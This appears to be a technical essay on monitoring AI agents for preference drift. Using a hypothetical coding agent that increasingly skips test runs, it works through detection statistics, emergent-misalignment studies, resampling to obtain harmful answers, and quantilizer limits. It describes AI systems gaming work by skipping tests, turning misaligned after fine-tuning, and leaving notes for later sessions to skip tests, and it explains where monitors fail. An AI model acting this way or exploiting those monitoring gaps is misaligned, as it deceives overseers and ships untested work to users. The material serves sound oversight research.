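Each dose was a separate fine-tune of the original model. The step near 90% therefore shows that a small difference in training data can produce a large difference in behaviour, but not that a single model would change suddenly over time or that a model drifting in use would follow either curve. The questions also asked what the model would do in a chat, while an overseer of the coding agent would count what it actually did. Kaplan studied only two small models, and it is unknown whether reasoning hides drift over as wide a range in larger ones.

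### When the change itself is abrupt

Following one model through training shows more directly how fast its preferences change. Much of this work concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In 2025 Turner, Soligo and colleagues, whose medical data Kaplan used, produced the effect with very small changes to a model's weights and reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), which reviews this work, says the model learns internal directions for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps.

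Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, could reproduce only part of this. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and measured how the direction of its weight changes turned from step to step. Misaligned answers increased quickly, and the direction turned suddenly near step 200, but the two did not coincide, and the turn did not recur in later rounds of training. They also found that an apparently instant recovery, after 40 good examples, was largely due to the good answers being longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, the model was no longer resistant to further harmful training.

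In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two. In one of these, DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment stayed near zero until step 8 of 40 and then worsened sharply. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe a smoother process, in which misalignment usually rises logarithmically as the training loss (the model's error on its training examples) falls. These findings are compatible because the loss can fall very quickly, so misalignment that rises smoothly as the loss falls may still rise suddenly over time.

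Ordinary training can also change a model's values quickly. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed Llama and Qwen models through the two stages that usually turn a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers asked the models 550 questions on contested subjects such as immigration and abortion, and sampled five answers to each at a temperature of 0.7. Most of the change came early in the first stage, when the model learns to imitate example answers. In one Llama model, the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training steps.

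Bhatia and colleagues found that the second stage, which trains the model to prefer some answers over others, changed these stances little with standard data, in which the preferred and rejected answers mostly expressed similar values. When the researchers built pairs of answers that took opposite sides, one common training method shifted the model's stance strongly, while another, which penalizes departures from the earlier model, hardly moved it. How fast an AI's preferences drift may therefore depend on the stage of training, the data and the method.

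No decision rule can make an abrupt change gradual. Suppose a single update moves the coding agent's preference gap from −3 to 1. A softmax agent at a temperature of 1 would go from skipping 9 test runs one week to 146 the next, and a deterministic agent from none to 200. The softmax agent does give an earlier warning if the update stops short of zero. A jump from −3 to −1 would raise its skipped test runs from 9 to 54, enough for an overseer to investigate before the next update, while the deterministic agent would still run every test.

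If the jump occurs during training, a developer can look for it in saved versions of the model. Internal measurements do not reliably reveal it earlier than behaviour does. Nghiem and colleagues checked models every 10 steps in 24 training runs that led to misalignment. Their internal monitor detected a problem before the behaviour crossed the danger threshold in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. But a developer who finds the jump before release can still go back to an earlier version. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, Schreiber and Goldstein found a saved version with no detectable misalignment that kept at least 90% of the coding skill the training was meant to teach.

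## Detecting drift from frequencies: baselines, sample sizes and warning time

An overseer who wants to correct an agent before its preference gap changes sign has to notice the drift first. If the agent at least roughly follows the softmax rule, the overseer can count how often it takes an action and judge whether the count has risen more than chance would explain. To do this, the overseer chooses which situations to count, measures a baseline, picks the smallest change worth catching, sets a tolerable rate of false alarms, decides what an alarm will trigger, and then monitors the agent.

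### Cases and baseline

The overseer of the coding agent first needs to define a case narrowly. A case might be a finished task in an existing project whose full tests take between ten and thirty minutes, where the agent always has the same two options. Cases taken from the agent's ordinary work show what it really does, but that work changes from month to month. A fixed set of test tasks avoids those changes, although the agent may learn to recognize it.

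The baseline should come from a frozen copy of the agent, because drift during the measurement would distort it. If the overseer averaged the deployed agent's first five weeks at a temperature of 1, the baseline would be 5.8% instead of 4.7%. The baseline should also use many tasks. Chance leaves its log-odds uncertain by about 0.15 with 1,000 tasks, equivalent to a week and a half of drift, and by 0.33 with 200 tasks.

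Each model needs its own baseline and alarm threshold. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), detection rules developed on GPT-4o mini worked badly on two other models. One rule caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. Another caught 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 conversations without drift.

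### The smallest change worth catching

Suppose the overseer compares a baseline group of tasks with a later group of the same size. The number of tasks needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ is the baseline skip rate and p₁ the later one. The 1.96 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Their sum, 2.8, is the number of standard errors that Kaplan uses to define the smallest detectable drift in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. For ten weeks of drift at a temperature of 1, which takes the skip rate from 4.7% to 11.9%,

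n = 7.85 × (0.0452 + 0.1050) / 0.0718² ≈ 230.

The table gives the same calculation for other amounts of drift.

| Weeks of drift | Later skip rate | Tasks needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 33,000 |
| 5 | 7.6% | 1,100 |
| 10 | 11.9% | 230 |
| 20 | 26.9% | 40 |

Detecting a single week of drift would take more than three years of the agent's work for each group, so the overseer has to wait for a larger change. How large a change the overseer can wait for depends on how long a correction takes. If it takes four weeks, an overseer who detected the drift only in week 20 would still have time to spare, but not if the gap were rising three times as fast. A large baseline reduces the number of later tasks needed. If the overseer knew the baseline rate exactly, about 90 later tasks would be enough to detect the ten-week change.

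### Monitoring without constant false alarms

The 5% risk of a false alarm applies to a single test. If the overseer ran an independent test every week for 30 weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 79%, even if the agent never changed. In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) points out that any test of this kind will eventually raise a false alarm if someone keeps repeating it. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured the problem on streams of scores from language models. Re-testing a rolling average after every new observation, which Li describes as standard industry practice, raised false alarms in 75% of the unchanged streams on one dataset and 67% on another.

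The *cumulative sum* method, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, suits continuous monitoring better. It keeps a running score that starts at zero. After task n, the score becomes

S(n) = max(0, S(n − 1) + ln[P₁(x) / P₀(x)]),

where x is what the agent did, P₀(x) is the probability of that action at the baseline rate, and P₁(x) is its probability at the rate the overseer wants to catch. With rates of 4.7% and 11.9%, a skipped test run adds 0.92 and a completed one subtracts 0.078. The score never falls below zero, so months of good behaviour don't build up credit that would delay an alarm. The overseer raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

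In this example, the score amounts to adding 1 for every skip and subtracting 0.078 for every task, so it counts skipped runs in excess of 7.8% of tasks. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) uses similar arithmetic without probabilities. It adds up the amounts by which a measure of unfairness exceeds a limit plus a small allowance, so many small excesses can trigger an alarm even if no single one would. The paper tests this only on simulated drift.

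A threshold of 9.2, the natural logarithm of 10,000, guarantees that false alarms will be at least 10,000 tasks apart on average, or 50 weeks for the coding agent. Once the skip rate has reached 11.9%, the score rises on average by

0.119 × 0.922 − 0.881 × 0.078 ≈ 0.041

per task. This is the information that each task provides, in units called nats. Dividing the threshold by it gives a delay of about 225 tasks, or just over a week. *Trivium* (2026) gives the same relation in general form, and adds that it holds only if the change makes a detectable difference to whatever is being measured.

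The guarantee greatly understates the average time between false alarms. By a standard approximation, that time would be more than 300,000 tasks, or about 30 years. A threshold of 6 would still keep false alarms more than a year apart on average and would cut the delay to about 150 tasks.

As false alarms become rarer, CUSUM approaches the shortest delay that any detector can achieve, according to *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026). Practical detectors can be much slower. The paper tests how quickly detectors notice that a language model has started to make things up in a response. It calculates a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens at a 1% false-alarm rate, but a CUSUM with a learned score took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases it caught.

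The coding agent's skip rate climbs to 11.9% over ten weeks rather than jumping there. The score starts to rise steadily when the rate passes 7.8%, in week 6, and will probably pass 9.2 in week 8 or 9, more than 20 weeks before the gap changes sign. A poor baseline could make this warning unreliable. If the true starting rate were 8%, the score would climb even without drift, and a baseline of only 200 tasks would show nine skips or fewer about 4% of the time.

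A CUSUM will still raise a false alarm eventually. Li's method instead limits the chance of ever raising one. It works like a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that something has changed, at odds that would be fair if nothing had. If nothing has changed, the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. On Li's unchanged streams, this method raised false alarms about 3% of the time. However, a gambler who bets heavily during a long quiet period has little money left when the change comes. If the overseer multiplied the same probability ratios together without resetting the score at zero, ten quiet weeks would add about 1,500 tasks to the delay. Li reduces this loss by sizing each bet according to how far earlier observations have departed from the baseline.

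### Warning time

At a low temperature, the agent skips almost no tests at first, so the overseer is waiting for the first few skips. Suppose the gap rises by r a week and will reach zero in s weeks, so that it now stands at −rs. While skips are rare, the skip rate is close to exp(−rs/T). With N tasks a week, the expected number of skips up to this point is the sum over all earlier weeks, which is approximately

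(NT/r) × exp(−rs/T).

Setting this equal to one gives the time between the first skip and the crossing:

s = (T/r) ln(NT/r).

For the coding agent at a temperature of 0.1, T/r is one week and s is ln 200, or about 5.3 weeks. The table shows, for three temperatures, how many weeks before the crossing the first skip should appear.

| Temperature | 200 tasks a week | 2,000 tasks a week |
|---|---|---|
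| 0.05 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| 0.2 | 12.0 | 16.6 |

Doubling the temperature more than doubles the warning time, while ten times as many tasks add only a few weeks. But the first skip is not a reliable sign of drift, because an overseer who saw no skips in a 1,000-task baseline could rule out only skip rates above about 0.3%, and at that rate one skip in a week would be unremarkable. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent skips three or four test runs in week 26 and nine or ten in week 27, so reliable detection leaves three or four weeks of warning, which would barely be enough for a correction that takes four weeks.

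At a temperature of 1, the formula gives 76 weeks, which is longer than the whole drift. The agent therefore skips some tests from the start, so the overseer has to detect a change in how often it skips them, as the CUSUM does.

An overseer can estimate how much time is left by extending the line through the weekly log-odds, but the estimate is rough soon after an alarm. With a 1,000-task baseline, 200 tasks a week and steady drift, its standard error would be about five weeks in week 10 and two and a half weeks in week 15. An overseer who gets an alarm in week 9 should therefore not count on having 21 weeks left.

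### Near-ties as an early signal

The information that one task gives about the gap is p(1 − p)/T², where p is the skip rate. For a gap of −3, this is greatest at a temperature of about 1.25. Lowering the temperature makes the choice respond more sharply to the gap, but it also pushes the skip rate towards zero, and below 1.25 the second effect is stronger, so each task gives less information.

When the agent is nearly indifferent, however, a low temperature makes drift easier to detect. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) proves that as a language model's temperature approaches zero, a small change in the model becomes undetectable from prompts with one clearly leading token, but ever easier to detect from *border inputs*, which are prompts where two tokens tie for first place. Suppose the coding agent is indifferent about testing on some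 tasks, perhaps because their tests take hours. At a temperature of 0.1, one week of drift would raise its skip rate on those tasks from 50% to 73%. The overseer could detect this with about 66 tasks in each group, but would need about 6,300 in each group at a temperature of 1.

Chauvin and colleagues used border inputs to monitor 53 endpoints, the addresses through which companies offer language models to other software. Each day for 23 days, they sent up to five prompts to each endpoint and sampled three answers per prompt. They found lasting changes at eight endpoints. One provider confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one. In tests on open models, the method could often detect a single step of fine-tuning.

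A border input stops being useful once drift breaks the tie. After five weeks of drift at a temperature of 0.1, the agent would skip more than 99% of the tests on the tasks that had been tied. An overseer would need a series of tasks with progressively shorter tests, so that a new group came close to a tie every few weeks. The overseer would also have to assume that the agent's preferences on these tasks drift along with its preferences on other tasks. If they do, the overseer can see gradual drift without making the agent erratic on tasks where it has a clear preference.

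### What can imitate or hide drift

The skip rate can change without any change in the agent's preferences. Suppose the agent skips 2% of short test suites and 30% of long ones, and long suites make up 10% of its tasks. Its overall skip rate is 4.8%. If a new customer brings the share of long suites to 35%, the rate rises to 11.8%, about as much as ten weeks of drift would produce. A drop in the share of long suites could hide real drift. The overseer can avoid both errors by tracking short and long suites separately, or by averaging their current skip rates with the baseline shares as weights.

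Tasks can also depend on one another. A slow test server may lead the agent to skip every test in one project for an afternoon, and Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, notes that a model's earlier responses, and the reactions to them, shape the requests that follow. If tasks come in groups of m and the correlation within a group is ρ, then n tasks are worth only

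n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 projects of ten tasks each and a correlation of 0.2, the agent's 200 tasks a week are worth about 71. Detecting ten weeks of drift would then take about 640 tasks in each group instead of 230. For the same reason, Kaplan treats each question, not each of its six paraphrases, as the independent unit.

Running many copies of the agent provides more data, but the copies share the same weights and often the same instructions. A single update can therefore shift them all, so alarms from ten copies are not ten independent confirmations. Chauvin and colleagues found that a border input for a model at one provider was more likely than chance to be a border input for the same model at another provider, but they found almost no such link between different models. If shared influences move the log-odds of every copy up or down by about 0.2 from week to week,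 adding copies cannot reduce the uncertainty of a weekly reading below 0.2, which is equivalent to two weeks of drift.

The measuring instrument can drift as well. The coding agent's log shows whether it ran the tests, but an overseer may need a language model to judge whether the tests the agent wrote were adequate, and the provider may update that model without notice. Li has the judge regularly re-score a fixed set of human-labelled answers. Changes in the monitored system cannot affect these scores, so if they shift, the judge has changed. In experiments with a real update to a Gemini model used as the judge, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another, and missed the change in the other 10. But the fixed answers have to be re-scored often enough. When Li used 50 of them, re-scored one after every 20 items, and made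 the judge harsher, the method wrongly attributed the change to the monitored system in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset.

Updating the baseline can also hide drift. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, show that a baseline calculated from recent data absorbs a lasting change, while a fixed one also raises alarms about legitimate changes. If the overseer compared each week's skip rate with the average of the previous four weeks, the expected difference would stay below about 1.6 standard errors until the gap reached zero. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a rule of this kind, which raised an alarm when a reading was at least 12 standard deviations above the average of a window of 100 readings. It flagged 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints over more than four months. The rule suits sudden replacements of one model by another,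 but a slow drift could raise the average along with the readings.

### Separating temperature from preference

A change of temperature is harder to rule out, because a rise from 1 to 1.5 moves the log-odds of skipping tests from −3 to −2, just as ten weeks of drift would. The overseer can tell the two apart by tracking several *anchor choices*, unrelated decisions whose baseline log-odds are known. If the temperature goes from T₀ to T₁, every choice changes by the same factor:

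new log-odds = old log-odds × T₀/T₁.

A change in the agent's preference for testing moves only the choices that involve testing. The table compares the two cases for four choices.

| Choice | Baseline log-odds | Temperature rises to 1.5 | Preference for testing weakens by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the tests | −3 | −2 | −2 |
| Delete old files without asking | −2 | −1.3 | −2 |
| Use library A instead of an equally good B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
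| Fix a known bug before adding a feature | 2 | 1.3 | 2 |

The library choice can't be used to detect a change in temperature, because its log-odds are zero at any temperature. The overseer needs anchor choices in which the agent has a clear preference, some with log-odds above zero and some below. General carelessness would make the agent delete files and skip tests more often, and so would a higher temperature. But a higher temperature would also make the agent less likely to choose any option it usually prefers, even in choices unrelated to care. Detecting the change in the bug-fixing choice, from 88% to 79%, would take about 265 trials each before and after the change.

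Variation among tasks can serve the same purpose. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a monitor for lending risk models that tests whether a model still separates risky loans from safe ones, regardless of changes in the overall level of risk. The equivalent for the coding agent is to monitor which tests it skips rather than how many. The difference in log-odds between long and short test suites stays the same if the agent's preference shifts equally on all tasks, but shrinks if the temperature rises.

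If all the agent's preferences weaken by the same proportion, neither method can detect it, because the effect on the agent's choices is exactly the same as that of a higher temperature. An overseer who controls the temperature setting can check that it hasn't changed, but training can change how decisively a model chooses at the same setting.

### Thirty days of chatbot judgments

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, autumn 2026) shows some of these effects in commercial systems. Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to score the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents, from −5 to +5, and of 15 possible reforms, from 1 to 5. Each configuration scored all 55 items twice a day for 30 days, in a new chat each time, which gave 16,500 judgments.

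The two answers from the same day came from identical prompts, so the difference between them measured random variation. For the presidential actions, this difference averaged 0.27 to 0.39 points for the Claude and Gemini models and 0.55 for Mistral. Answers from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than answers from the same day. Vasilyev attributes most of this increase to the order of the items, which changed every day, because one more day of news could hardly affect judgments of actions taken months or years earlier. An overseer who ignored the effect of order would have mistaken it for rapid drift. Except for Mistral, answers given 25 days apart differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than answers given one day apart.

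Most of the change in Mistral's answers happened in a single step on 27 September, when Mistral moved the account to a new version of its service. The step was visible in the daily averages, but averaging over many pairs of days made it look like a steady rise in the difference, from 0.67 to about 1.0. An overseer who sees a gradual trend in pooled data should therefore check the individual days before concluding that preferences are drifting.

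Vasilyev found two other changes. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a later training cutoff date than usual, wrote longer comments and rated the reforms as less effective. On five days in the week before the release of Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral scores and expressed less confidence, then returned to normal on release day. Neither the interface nor the model's answers about itself showed this change, and its cause is unknown. The two Opus configurations, which differed only in how much effort the model put in, changed together, with a correlation of 0.93 between the average strength of their daily scores, so treating them as independent would have made the evidence look stronger than it was.

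The study measured opinions in consumer chatbots, not repeated actions by an agent, and it covered only a month, which is short compared with the drift in the worked example. But the largest changes it found were sudden or temporary changes in the service, and a CUSUM on the coding agent's skip rate could easily flag similar changes as drift.

### When random choice hides a change

Random action makes changes in an agent's preferences easier to see, but it can make changes in its surroundings harder to see. Lee and Shim (2025), in *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, simulated an agent in a small maze where it sometimes slipped sideways. They changed the chances of slipping by four amounts and used ten measures of similarity to compare the agent's routes before and after each change. The routes differed significantly in 37 of the 40 comparisons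 with a deterministic policy, but in only 32 with a randomized (softmax) policy.

The agent's randomness adds to that of the maze and makes the routes vary more even when nothing has changed. The evidence is limited to one maze, and several measures did not rise steadily with the size of the change, but the explanation is plausible. An overseer of the coding agent could face the same problem when judging a codebase by the number of failed tests. If the agent skips a varying share of the tests, the number of failures depends on how many it skips as well as on the code.

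### Deciding what an alarm triggers

Xie lists possible responses to an alarm, including an audit, human review, a fallback system and the suspension of a particular feature. The overseer should choose among them before monitoring starts, because it is tempting to explain away an inconvenient alarm.

For the coding agent, a score above 6 could start an inquiry. Within a day or two, somebody would check whether the model, its instructions, its options or the mix of tasks had changed, and run the anchor choices. If the score then passed 9.2 and none of these explained the rise, the operator would restore the last version that matched the baseline. If the crossing was forecast to be less than four weeks away, the operator would take the agent out of service without waiting for the inquiry to finish. Meanwhile, a separate program could record each decision to skip the tests and then run them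 anyway, which would protect users without interrupting the count.

After a correction, the overseer should reset the score to zero and measure the baseline again on the corrected agent. Xie similarly argues that statistical guarantees may no longer hold once a system's behaviour has changed. The overseer should also compare the new baseline with the original one. Otherwise, a series of corrections could each leave the agent slightly more willing to skip tests and add up to the drift the overseer set out to catch.

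## What acting at random costs: bad draws, repeated asking and lost predictability

An alarm in week 8 or 9 gives the coding agent's overseer more than 20 weeks to act. But getting this early warning means that users receive untested code, because every test run the softmax agent skips before week 30 is a bad draw.

### Counting the skipped tests

The expected number of skips up to week t is the skip rate added up over that time, multiplied by 200 tasks a week. For a softmax agent whose gap rises by 0.1 a week from −3, this comes to about

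2,000 × T × [ln(1 + exp(d(t)/T)) − ln(1 + exp(−3/T))].

The table gives the results, with the last column showing what the agent would skip if its preferences never changed.

| Agent | First 10 weeks of drift | All 30 weeks of drift | A year without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax, T = 0.1 | 0 | 140 | 0 |
| Softmax, T = 0.5 | 16 | 690 | 26 |
| Softmax, T = 1 | 157 | 1,290 | 490 |

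After the switch, the deterministic agent skips 200 test runs a week, so if somebody notices and takes it out of service within a day, it will have skipped about 29. If an overseer catches the T = 1 agent's drift in week 10, that agent will already have skipped 157. At that temperature, acting at random gives overseers earlier warning but does not reduce the number of bad acts. Stable agents that act at random also skip test runs. If one agent in ten drifts, the other nine together skip about 4,400 a year.

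Early warning is worth the drawbacks of acting at random when the operator can't simply stop the agent. If the agent has to stay in service during a four-week correction, the deterministic agent skips about 830 test runs before the correction is complete, while the T = 1 agent, caught in week 10, skips about 270. Early warning is also worth it when the new behaviour does irreversible damage, so that even one day of it is too much. Correction may also be harder after the switch, for instance because the agent has begun writing notes with instructions for later sessions to skip the tests.

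The case for randomizing is strongest when many copies of an agent would switch together. A thousand deterministic copies that share a drifting preference would skip about 29,000 test runs on the first day. The operator could instead randomize the decisions of one copy and keep the rest deterministic. The same 157 skipped runs would then be enough to warn the operator about the whole fleet, if the copies do drift together.

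At a lower temperature, the overseer can also get the warning after far fewer skipped tests. At T = 0.5, a CUSUM score set to catch a rise in the skip rate from 0.25% to 1.8% would pass the threshold of 9.2 in week 10 or 11. That is about two weeks later than at T = 1, but the agent would have skipped fewer than 20 test runs by then instead of about 130. The overseer would need a larger baseline, because 1,000 tasks would produce only two or three skips. They could get it by running a frozen copy on 20,000 tasks offline, where skipped tests harm nobody. However, the method would fail if the agent skipped even 2% of tests for reasons unrelated to its preferences, because those skips would hide the early rise.

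### How small chances add up

A rare bad draw becomes likely if an agent makes enough decisions. If each one goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n go right is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one bad draw is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at one in 10,000, this is about 1% after 100 decisions and 63% after 10,000.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the effect on five small language models. They used 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details, with no special wording to get around the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always wrote its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times at a temperature of 1, it gave at least one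 harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For the other models, this share ranged from 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B. Qwen2.5-7B matched Llama-3.1-8B on single answers, but reached only 63.9% after 10,000.

Another language model judged the answers, and its mistakes add up in the same way. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of the requests would appear to have produced harm. The judge was probably more accurate than this, because even if every flag on Olmo's answers was a mistake, its error rate on them was only about one in 50,000. That rate would not explain the result for Llama unless the judge made many more mistakes on Llama's answers.

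Users send popular models far more than 10,000 requests. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million requests a day and has a one in a million chance of answering each harmfully. It would produce one harmful answer a day on average and would have a 63% chance of producing at least one on any given day.

Suppose the coding agent could also delete a customer's database. For it to do so in only one in a billion decisions at a temperature of 1, it would have to prefer leaving the database alone by ln(10⁹), or about 20.7. That is about seven times its initial preference for running the tests. At 200 decisions a week, one agent would have about a one in 100,000 chance of deleting a database in a year. But a million copies would make about ten billion decisions a year and delete about ten databases.

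Such rare actions would not reveal drift either. Thirty weeks of drift at 0.1 a week would multiply the probability by 20, to about one in 50 million, and the overseer of a single agent would still expect to see no deletions. If a catastrophic action is rare enough to tolerate, it happens too seldom for an overseer to measure drift by counting it, so a designer has no reason to leave it to chance.

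Developers can estimate how likely some rare events are before release, without waiting for one to happen. Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then sampled answers from the altered model. To correct for the alteration, they weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, but the method requires access to the model's weights and covers only the requests that somebody thought to test.

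### Limiting what a bad draw can do

Softmax gives every available option some probability, so a designer who wants to exclude an action has to remove it before the draw. A program outside the agent could block unacceptable actions, such as deleting data, and let the agent randomize among the rest. The overseer would then lose direct evidence of the agent's preference for the blocked actions and would have to rely on milder choices, such as whether the agent archives old files without asking.

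Randomizing only where people can undo the result also helps. Suppose a tenth of the agent's tasks involve internal tools whose code is easy to roll back, and the agent randomizes only on those. At a temperature of 1, it would skip about 130 test runs over the 30 weeks instead of 1,290. The alarm would come in about week 15, after about 30 skips. That leaves 15 weeks of warning if the agent's preferences about customers' code drift at the same pace. Where an action can be done in part, a proportional policy avoids bad draws altogether.

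Neither precaution covers harmful actions that nobody has thought of. For these, the quantilizer offers a limit on expected harm. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, proved the limit in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and q the top fraction from which the quantilizer samples. To make the probabilities in that fraction add up to one, the quantilizer divides them by q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

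P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Multiplying both sides by the harm c(a) that each action does, which may be any number from zero upwards, and adding up over all actions gives

Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, or ten times for a quantilizer that samples from the top 10%. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful. If trusted engineers wrongly delete a database once in a million tasks, this quantilizer will do so at most once in 100,000 tasks.

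Any rule that guarantees this limit for every possible kind of harm must keep each action's probability at or below γ(a)/q. If an action's probability were higher, a harm caused only by that action could exceed the limit. The best rule by the agent's own values therefore gives the highest-ranked actions their maximum probability, as a quantilizer does.

Softmax has no such limit, even with a reference policy, because a high enough value can turn a one-in-a-million action into a near certainty. But a designer could combine the two rules by capping each action's softmax probability at γ(a)/q. If trusted engineers skip 1% of test runs and q is 0.1, the cap is 10%. At a temperature of 1, the agent would reach it in week 8. The cap would hardly delay the CUSUM alarm, and even after week 30 the agent would skip only about 20 test runs a week.

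The limit is weaker when harm comes from a combination of actions. Suppose a fault reaches users only if two linked tasks both go untested. Engineers who independently skip 1% of test runs would let this happen in one of every 10,000 pairs. An agent that quantilizes each decision separately could skip up to 10% of test runs, which would let it happen in one of every 100 pairs. That is 100 times the engineers' rate, compared with ten times for a single task, and each further task that the harm depends on multiplies the factor by another ten. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations that quantilizers handle badly.

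*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) identifies another condition, which is that the agent's stated goal may leave out some harms but only a limited amount of good. Otherwise, people's ordinary actions might do great harm that is offset by great benefits, with neither counted in the stated goal, and the quantilizer might keep the harms while losing the benefits.

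Carey also tried quantilizers on three computer games with deliberately flawed goals. In video pinball, an agent that maximized the score trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. Quantilizers trained on recordings of human players achieved the designer's real goal better than the maximizing agents in all three games. But they clearly beat simple imitation of the players only at making a simulated robot hop. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, where the theory had favoured them most. These quantilizers only approximated the ideal rule. How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a reply to a reader on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

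### Asking again until the draw is favourable

The chance of a bad draw also depends on whether somebody is trying to get one. Suppose a contractor who is paid by the task wants to avoid waiting for a full test run. If the coding agent skips 4.7% of test runs and makes a new random draw for each submission, the contractor can keep cancelling and resubmitting the same code until the agent skips the tests. Over 15 attempts, the chance of at least one skip is more than half.

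*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested how often repetition changes a language model's decision. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests five times at each of four temperatures, and another model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. On average, the label changed between repeats for 7.8% of requests at a temperature of 0 and 19.4% at a temperature of 1. Some of these changes occurred because the labelling model gave different labels to identical answers.

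In 454 combinations of a model and a request, only 13% of the total, the model complied at least once in 20 answers. For half of these, Larsen estimates that someone would need no more than two attempts on average to get compliance. However, 20 answers are too few to find most of the requests that succeed once in several hundred attempts. Llama 3.1 8B gave unstable answers to 89% of requests involving copyrighted text, the highest share of any category, compared with 22% for hacking. Much of what people could get by asking repeatedly may therefore not have been very dangerous.

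Randomness did not make the models more compliant on average. They complied least at a temperature of 1, which Larsen suggests may be because their answers were less coherent. A higher temperature can therefore help someone who asks repeatedly without helping someone who asks once.

An operator could limit the number of attempts. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) develops a way to predict, for each prompt, how many answers a model is likely to give before the first unsafe one. In principle, the operator could stop accepting repeats well before the model reaches that number.

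### When randomness protects

In other situations, randomness makes an agent harder to exploit. Suppose the coding agent reviews code from outside contributors but has time to check only some of it. If it always checked only the large changes, contributors could hide poor work in small ones.

Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. Let g be what a contributor gains from breaking the rules, f the penalty if caught, k the cost of an inspection and r the inspector's reward for catching someone. No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always checks, nobody breaks the rules and the checks are a waste, but if the inspector stops checking, breaking the rules pays again. If the inspector checks a share y of the work at random, a contributor who breaks the rules gains g − yf on average. If contributors break the rules with probability x, an inspection gains xr − k. Setting both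 to zero gives the equilibrium in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025):

y = g/f and x = k/r.

If the penalty for breaking the rules is ten times the gain, randomly checking just over 10% of changes is enough to make the expected penalty larger than the gain.

Committing to the random rule in advance helps the inspector. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) considers an inspector who can make only a limited number of visits, which the other side can count. If the inspector commits, the other side obeys the rules as long as any visits remain. A designer can commit an AI to a random rule by publishing the inspection rate and having a separate program make the draws, since language models are bad at choosing randomly.

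The inspection rate depends on the contributor's gain and penalty, not on how much the agent values inspections. An agent following this rule would keep checking the same share of changes even as its own preference for checking faded. The random rule that best protects against cheating therefore doesn't reveal drift in the agent's preferences, and a designer who wants to prevent cheating and detect drift has to randomize separately for each purpose.

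Whether randomness helps or hurts depends largely on how much a person loses when an attempt fails. A contributor whose poor work is caught is penalized, but someone who repeats a request to a chatbot usually loses only a few seconds. Operators can increase that loss, for instance by suspending accounts after several refused requests, but this also punishes people who repeat a request innocently.

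### Tying the draw to the case

Fixing the draw for each case is another way to stop people from repeating a request until they get the result they want. For the coding agent, a program could scramble a secret key and a task's ticket number into a number u between 0 and 1. The agent skips the tests if u is below its current skip probability. Across many tasks, u is spread evenly, so the agent still skips 4.7% of test runs at the start. But the same ticket always produces the same u, so resubmitting it gains nothing while the skip probability stays the same.

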